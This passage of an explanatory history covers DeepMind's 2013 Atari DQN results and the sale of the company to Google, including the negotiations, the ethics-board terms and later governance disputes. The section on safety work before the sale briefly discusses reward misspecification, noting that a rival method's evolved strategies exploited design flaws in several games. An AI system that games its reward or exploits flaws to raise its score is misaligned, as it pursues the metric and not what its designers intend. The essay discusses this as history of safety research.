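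The program also needed to try moves it did not yet rate highly. It began by choosing every move at random, and the share of random moves fell to 10% over the first million frames. Training lasted 10 million frames, or at least 46 hours of play at the console's normal speed. The estimates never diverged in any of the seven games, although Mnih and colleagues had no mathematical guarantee that they wouldn't.

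### The scores

Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and learning settings for all seven games, except that the program chose an action on every third frame in *Space Invaders* and every fourth frame in the others. Using every fourth frame in *Space Invaders* made the blinking lasers invisible. The table gives average scores, except for the human expert, whose scores are medians after about two hours of play on each game.

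| Game | Random moves | Best earlier learning method | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN beat the earlier learning methods on every game, though those methods had extra help, such as treating each colour as a separate layer of the image. Mnih and colleagues claimed the best result on only six of the seven games, because a program that evolved its strategies had once scored 1,720 on *Space Invaders*, against 1,075 for DQN's best game. That program relied on a hand-built object detector and on finding one fixed sequence of moves that happened to work.

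The comparison with people is less impressive. The expert lost at *Pong* by three points, which suggests a competent player rather than a champion. DQN scored about a tenth of the expert's total at *Q\*bert* and 6% at *Seaquest*. Mnih and colleagues explained that these games, like *Space Invaders*, require a strategy that extends over a long time. They generously described DQN's result at *Beam Rider*, 55% of the expert's score, as "close to human performance".

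The Millicosm review declares the Atari challenge "complete" in December 2013, when an audience at NIPS watched the program play *Breakout*. But the seven games it had been tested on were a small part of the console's catalogue, and it had outscored the human expert on only three. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, dates success across 57 games to 2020. Braun's sources at the conference remembered a demonstration of *Pong*, and DeepMind may well have shown both games.

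In the best-known story about DQN, it learned to tunnel through the side of the *Breakout* wall and bounce the ball around behind it. This strategy appears in the longer version of the paper that *Nature* published in 2015, after DeepMind had changed the method. The 2013 version does not include it, and it is uncertain whether the NIPS audience saw it.

Braun thought the demonstration technically impressive but close to the published state of the art. He was right that the components were not new, since Q-learning dated from around 1990 and Riedmiller had combined it with neural networks in 2005. But the scores were a large advance, above all in *Breakout*, where the best earlier learning method had averaged 6 points. Google's engineers were interested enough to inspect the code before the purchase.

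### Legg's milestone

In the 2011 LessWrong interview, Legg had said "we'll be getting close" to human-level AI when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding from one game to another.

DQN met the requirement about raw perception, but seven games from one console are a narrow range, and nothing it learned in one game carried over to another. Mnih and colleagues trained a new network for each game, starting from random weights. Training on *Breakout* therefore gave no head start on *Pong*, although both games consist of hitting a ball with a bat and a person who has played one needs only a few seconds to grasp the other.

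DQN looks better by Legg and Hutter's formula than by the 2011 milestone. Under the formula, an agent can start afresh in each environment, so an algorithm that learns many games from scratch counts as fairly general. The milestone is stricter, and probably closer to what most people mean by understanding. At the end of 2011, Legg had also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. DQN had simple forms of vision and control, but no hearing or language.

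### Safety work before the sale

Very little is on record about AGI safety work at DeepMind in these years. "Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2013) does not mention the subject. No safety publication from the company before 2014 is widely known, nor is any employee whose main job was safety. DeepMind was secretive and may have done safety work that it never made public, but a small effort would be consistent with the doubts Legg expressed in 2011 about abstract safety analysis.

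TIME reports that Legg has led DeepMind's AGI technical safety team, but doesn't say when the team began or when he gave his frank talks to job applicants. The only listener it names, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, joined well after the sale. If Legg was already giving these talks before 2014, they warned recruits about the risks but did nothing to reduce them, and may have turned away the people who were most worried.

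By late 2013 DeepMind had the sort of weak but real system that Legg thought safety research needed. The Atari work already contained small examples of a problem that later occupied the field, which is that the reward a program learns to pursue may differ from what its designers want. Mnih and colleagues counted every gain in score as 1 during training so that one learning rate would suit all the games, and they acknowledged that DQN therefore could not distinguish large gains from small ones. They treated this as a technical matter, as they did their observation that strategies evolved by a rival method had exploited design flaws in several games.

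Publishing the DQN paper was hard to reconcile with Hassabis's hope of keeping a single team far ahead. The paper contained the full algorithm, the network design and most of the settings, so from December 2013 any large company could copy DeepMind's best work. The decision was still reasonable, because DQN endangered nobody and academics expect to publish.

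## Why did the founders sell to Google, and on what terms?

The founders sold because Google could offer far more money and computing power than they could get alone, and because it accepted conditions on how it would use their work. Google paid about $650m. The fullest account of the sale is Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which relies partly on interviews in which Hassabis, one of the sellers, recalled events about a decade later.

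### Larry Page's argument

At a birthday party Musk gave in June 2013, Page, then Google's chief executive, urged Hassabis to sell DeepMind to Google. Page argued that Hassabis would first have to build an enormous business if he wanted to pay for AGI himself, and building Google had taken Page fifteen years. Google already had the money and computers, so Hassabis could use those and get on with the science.

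The argument suited a man who disliked raising money and whose Series C round had just fallen well short of its target. Page was probably sincere. According to Hodson, Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company.

Page and Musk may have quarrelled about AI at the same party. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, writes that Musk warned that machines might replace people. Page replied that this would simply be the next stage of evolution, and called Musk a "specist", someone biased towards his own species. Isaacson puts the party in Napa Valley, California, while Mallaby puts it in Tarrytown, New York. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk gave a later date in court in April 2026, testifying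 that Page insulted him at a meeting in 2015. The date matters because a quarrel in 2013 would help explain why Musk tried to stop the sale, but one in 2015 could explain only why he helped found OpenAI.

### The autumn talks and Facebook's offer

When serious talks with Google began that autumn, the founders asked about research budgets and oversight before they would discuss a price. This fits their stated priorities and was also shrewd bargaining, because a buyer that has already promised years of funding has shown how much it wants the company.

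Suleyman strengthened the founders' negotiating position by leading Google to think that DeepMind's rich backers were more willing to keep funding the company than they were. The bluff was plausible because the shareholders included Thiel's fund, Musk and Li Ka-shing's investment firm. Google could not easily find out that Thiel's fund had refused to lead the last round.

Facebook then offered more money than Google. Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, and used the conversation as a test. Zuckerberg was enthusiastic about AI, but equally so about virtual reality and 3D printing. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis turned him down because Zuckerberg couldn't see that AI mattered more than the other two.

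The story flatters Hassabis, but Facebook's later actions support his reading. In March 2014 it agreed to pay about $2bn for Oculus, a maker of virtual reality headsets, roughly three times what Google had paid for DeepMind. Facebook was also serious about AI. In December 2013 it hired Yann LeCun to run a new AI laboratory, and it tried to recruit Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's most important researchers. Kavukcuoglu stayed, but the attempt still threatened any sale, because a buyer would be paying mainly for people who were free to leave.

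Google sent Jeff Dean, one of its most senior engineers, to inspect DeepMind's code. DeepMind had no product or revenue, so the code was the best evidence of whether the team could build things as well as publish papers. Its main achievement to show was the Atari program. Google went ahead with the purchase after the inspection, and the new laboratory was to report to Dean.

### Musk's attempt to stop the sale

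Musk heard about Google's plan at the end of 2013. He and Luke Nosek, the Founders Fund partner on DeepMind's board, tried to raise the money for a rival offer. According to Isaacson, they shut themselves in a closet at a party in Los Angeles and spent an hour on Skype trying to persuade Hassabis. Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry".

Hassabis chose Google anyway. The LessWrong reviewer complains that Mallaby says little about why, and notes that other sources disagree about which offer promised DeepMind more autonomy. The reviewer thinks the reason was computing power, because Google could credibly promise enough of it, while Musk, without Thiel's support, might not have been able to raise the money.

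The reviewer adds that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. That is weak evidence about 2014, because both companies took billions of dollars from large technology companies and raised most of it after investors had seen from language models how much money AI could make. When it sold, DeepMind had a program that played some Atari games, and it had just struggled to raise $25m.

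According to Hodson, DeepMind spent £200m on staff in 2017 and lost £282m that year. Techyes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* gives a loss of £477m for 2019, or around $660m. Google covered that loss, which was about as large as the price it had paid for the company.

### What the trial showed about Musk and Hassabis

Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and produced many documents about his view of Hassabis. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis and often brought him up in OpenAI's early years. Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* reports that Brockman recalled a dinner about AI at which Musk's first question was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Mallaby writes that Musk also called Hassabis an evil genius, citing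 his past work on the computer game *Evil Genius*.

In February 2016 Musk wrote in an email that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and objected to its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The Decoder's *Elon Musk didn't want OpenAI to seem like Microsoft's "marketing bitch"* (2024) had quoted the email before the trial. The phrase is a hostile description of Hassabis's hope that a single team would build AGI. Musk thought such a team would have too much power.

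On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, Hassabis told Musk that giving AI away as open source was "actually very dangerous". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange, including a reply in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI. Musk answered "Yup".

PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a February 2018 message from Shivon Zilis, then on OpenAI's board, urging Musk to find a way to slow Hassabis down. Musk doubted that he could, and that December he wrote, "Unfortunately, humanity's future is in the hands of Demis."

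These emails were all written at least two years after the sale, so they are poor evidence of Musk's motives in 2013. On the closet call, he named Page as the man who should not control AI. According to the LessWrong review, Musk had recognised Hassabis's ability early and turned against him only after losing to Google. Musk's fear that one company would control AI may have been sincere from the start, but his hostility to Hassabis seems to have resulted from the failed bid.

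### The price

Google valued DeepMind by its number of scientists, at about $10m for each of 30 to 40 people, or $300m to $400m in total. The founders asked for roughly double, and the two sides settled on $650m, or between $16m and $22m a scientist.

Google had paid $44m for Geoffrey Hinton's three-person company in December 2012, just under $15m per person, which gave DeepMind's founders a good precedent for negotiating a price. Hinton and his students were more sought after than most of DeepMind's staff, but competition for researchers had grown fiercer since then, and Google was also buying a team that already worked together.

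Reports at the time gave lower figures. Gannes (2014), in *Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M*, broke the news on Sunday 26 January. Google confirmed the purchase but would not confirm the price. Oreskovic and Roumeliotis (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind*, noted that the $400m figure was unsourced. Other reports soon put the price above $500m, and City AM reported £400m, then about $660m.

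The lowest figure may therefore be a confusion of pounds with dollars. Or somebody may have leaked an early valuation, since the figure matches the top of Google's original range. Reporters knew very little about the company. Gannes listed Jaan Tallinn as a founder and left out Suleyman, while Oreskovic and Roumeliotis wrote that DeepMind started in 2012. Google has never published the price. Mallaby's $650m is the best figure available, because it agrees with City AM's and Mallaby explains how the two sides reached it.

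Hodson writes that the founders and early employees had earn-outs, which tied their payment to staying for some years and were due to end around 2019. One of Hodson's sources said Alphabet had pushed the founders' date back by two years.

### The change of directors

Google had taken over the board by the time the news came out. Companies House records that all three founders and the investors' representatives resigned as directors on Friday 24 January 2014. Three people replaced them that day: Kenneth Yi, an American attorney who gave Google's headquarters as his address; Graham Law, a company director based in Dublin; and Daniel Brunton, a London solicitor. A law firm's company took over from Suleyman as secretary. None of the founders has been a director of DeepMind Technologies since.

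From that Friday, the founders had no vote on the board of the company they had started. This is normal when a large company buys a small one, and Hassabis went on running the laboratory. But any protection the founders had against Google now had to come from the terms of the sale.

### The terms

The founders obtained four main conditions. DeepMind would stay in London, it would choose its own research, nobody would use its technology for military purposes, and a board with outside members would review its ethics and safety.

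The term with the best evidence is that DeepMind would stay in London. City AM reported this in January 2014, along with the news that the company would report to Dean, under Alan Eustace, a senior vice president. This placed DeepMind in Google's ordinary chain of command, so its autonomy had limits. Neither side has published the contract, so the evidence for research autonomy and the military ban comes mostly from the founders and people close to them.

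The press learned of the ethics board within days, but not who would sit on it or what it could do. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on one. They also noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies in December alone, including Boston Dynamics, which had contracts with the US military. A ban on military use therefore restricted what Google might want to do.

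Hodson's 2019 article contains the strongest claim about the board. It describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drafted and both companies signed in the year before the sale. The agreement reportedly gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it, so that Google could not take it over on its own.

This comes from one unnamed person familiar with the transaction. Another told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement but did not deny that it existed. It probably existed in some form, since lawyers on both sides would have wanted a promise this important in writing. It is much less certain how much force it had, because control over AGI means little until somebody decides that a system counts as AGI, and Hodson does not report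 who would decide.

### Why Google agreed

Don Harrison, who negotiated for Google, objected that the structure reduced Google's control over what it was buying. The objection was serious because Google would pay all of DeepMind's costs and carry all the financial risk, yet a board it did not control could stop it from using the most valuable result. A public company's managers would find that hard to justify to shareholders.

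Google accepted the terms anyway, mainly because it wanted the team and the team could go elsewhere. Facebook had offered more money, and researchers who felt cheated could resign soon after the sale. Page also wanted DeepMind for reasons beyond its likely profits. Giving up some control over AGI probably seemed a small concession in 2014, when few people in the industry expected it soon.

The terms were fragile for the same reason. They depended on bargaining power that the founders had before the sale and lost afterwards, as Google paid DeepMind's rising costs.

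### What became of the terms

DeepMind is still in London. It kept its research autonomy for several years, but that autonomy shrank. In November 2018 Google announced that it was moving DeepMind's health division, which Suleyman had led, into its own health business. According to Hodson, the partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link patient data to Google accounts, products or services, and many people thought the move broke that promise. DeepMind replied that no contract would move without the hospital's consent. In 2023 DeepMind merged with Google Brain, which ended what remained of its status as a separate laboratory.

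The safety board held one known meeting, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in August 2015. Musk attended as a member, with Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the investor Reid Hoffman and a few others. The meeting settled nothing, and Musk left thinking the board was worthless. Four months later, he and Hoffman were among OpenAI's backers. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed, because the two men had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard against it.

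Google never published a list of the board's members, which made the board easier to abandon because no outsider could ask a named member why it had stopped meeting. Choosing members was also difficult. People who understood AGI and cared about it in 2015 were quite likely to want their own laboratory, and people without that ambition would often have known too little to challenge DeepMind.

Hassabis and Suleyman then tried to regain some independence. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, drawing on Mallaby, reports that they got Hoffman to pledge $1bn towards separating DeepMind from Google, and that lawyers and bankers worked on the plan for three years. One proposal would have given DeepMind the legal structure of a non-profit, on the grounds that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money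 it had invested.

DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks about a new structure were over. Techyes reports that a Google council made up mostly of senior executives would oversee DeepMind's work from then on. The founders had spent years seeking a new structure, which suggests that they did not think the 2013 agreement gave them firm enough control of AGI.

The military ban no longer holds as a general rule. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. He argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In December 2025 the US Defense Department began offering Gemini to its staff through a platform called GenAI.mil. Much of that use is office work, which would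 violate a ban on all military use but not a ban on weapons.

### Boards or trusted people

According to Mallaby, Hassabis now doubts that a governance board would do the right thing in a real crisis, and thinks he can do more for safety through influence inside Google. His experience supports his doubt about boards. The board he negotiated for met once, and two of the people at the meeting later backed a competitor.

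The failure of this board is a weak argument against boards in general, though, because it had no public members, no regular meetings and no known power to stop anything. Mike Bracken resigned in December 2017 from a separate panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work, and people familiar with the matter told Hodson that he thought it was more for show than for oversight. He had reportedly asked Suleyman to give its members the powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, defended it on the grounds that its members could speak publicly about what they found.

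In a September 2017 message to Musk, Brockman and Sutskever made the best case against relying on a trusted person. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and concluded that OpenAI should not adopt a structure in which Musk could become a dictator either. The argument applies to Hassabis even if he is entirely trustworthy, because his influence lasts only while he holds a powerful post and Google listens to him. His move in August 2026 may have given him a wider say in Google's decisions, but he no longer runs the laboratory day to day.
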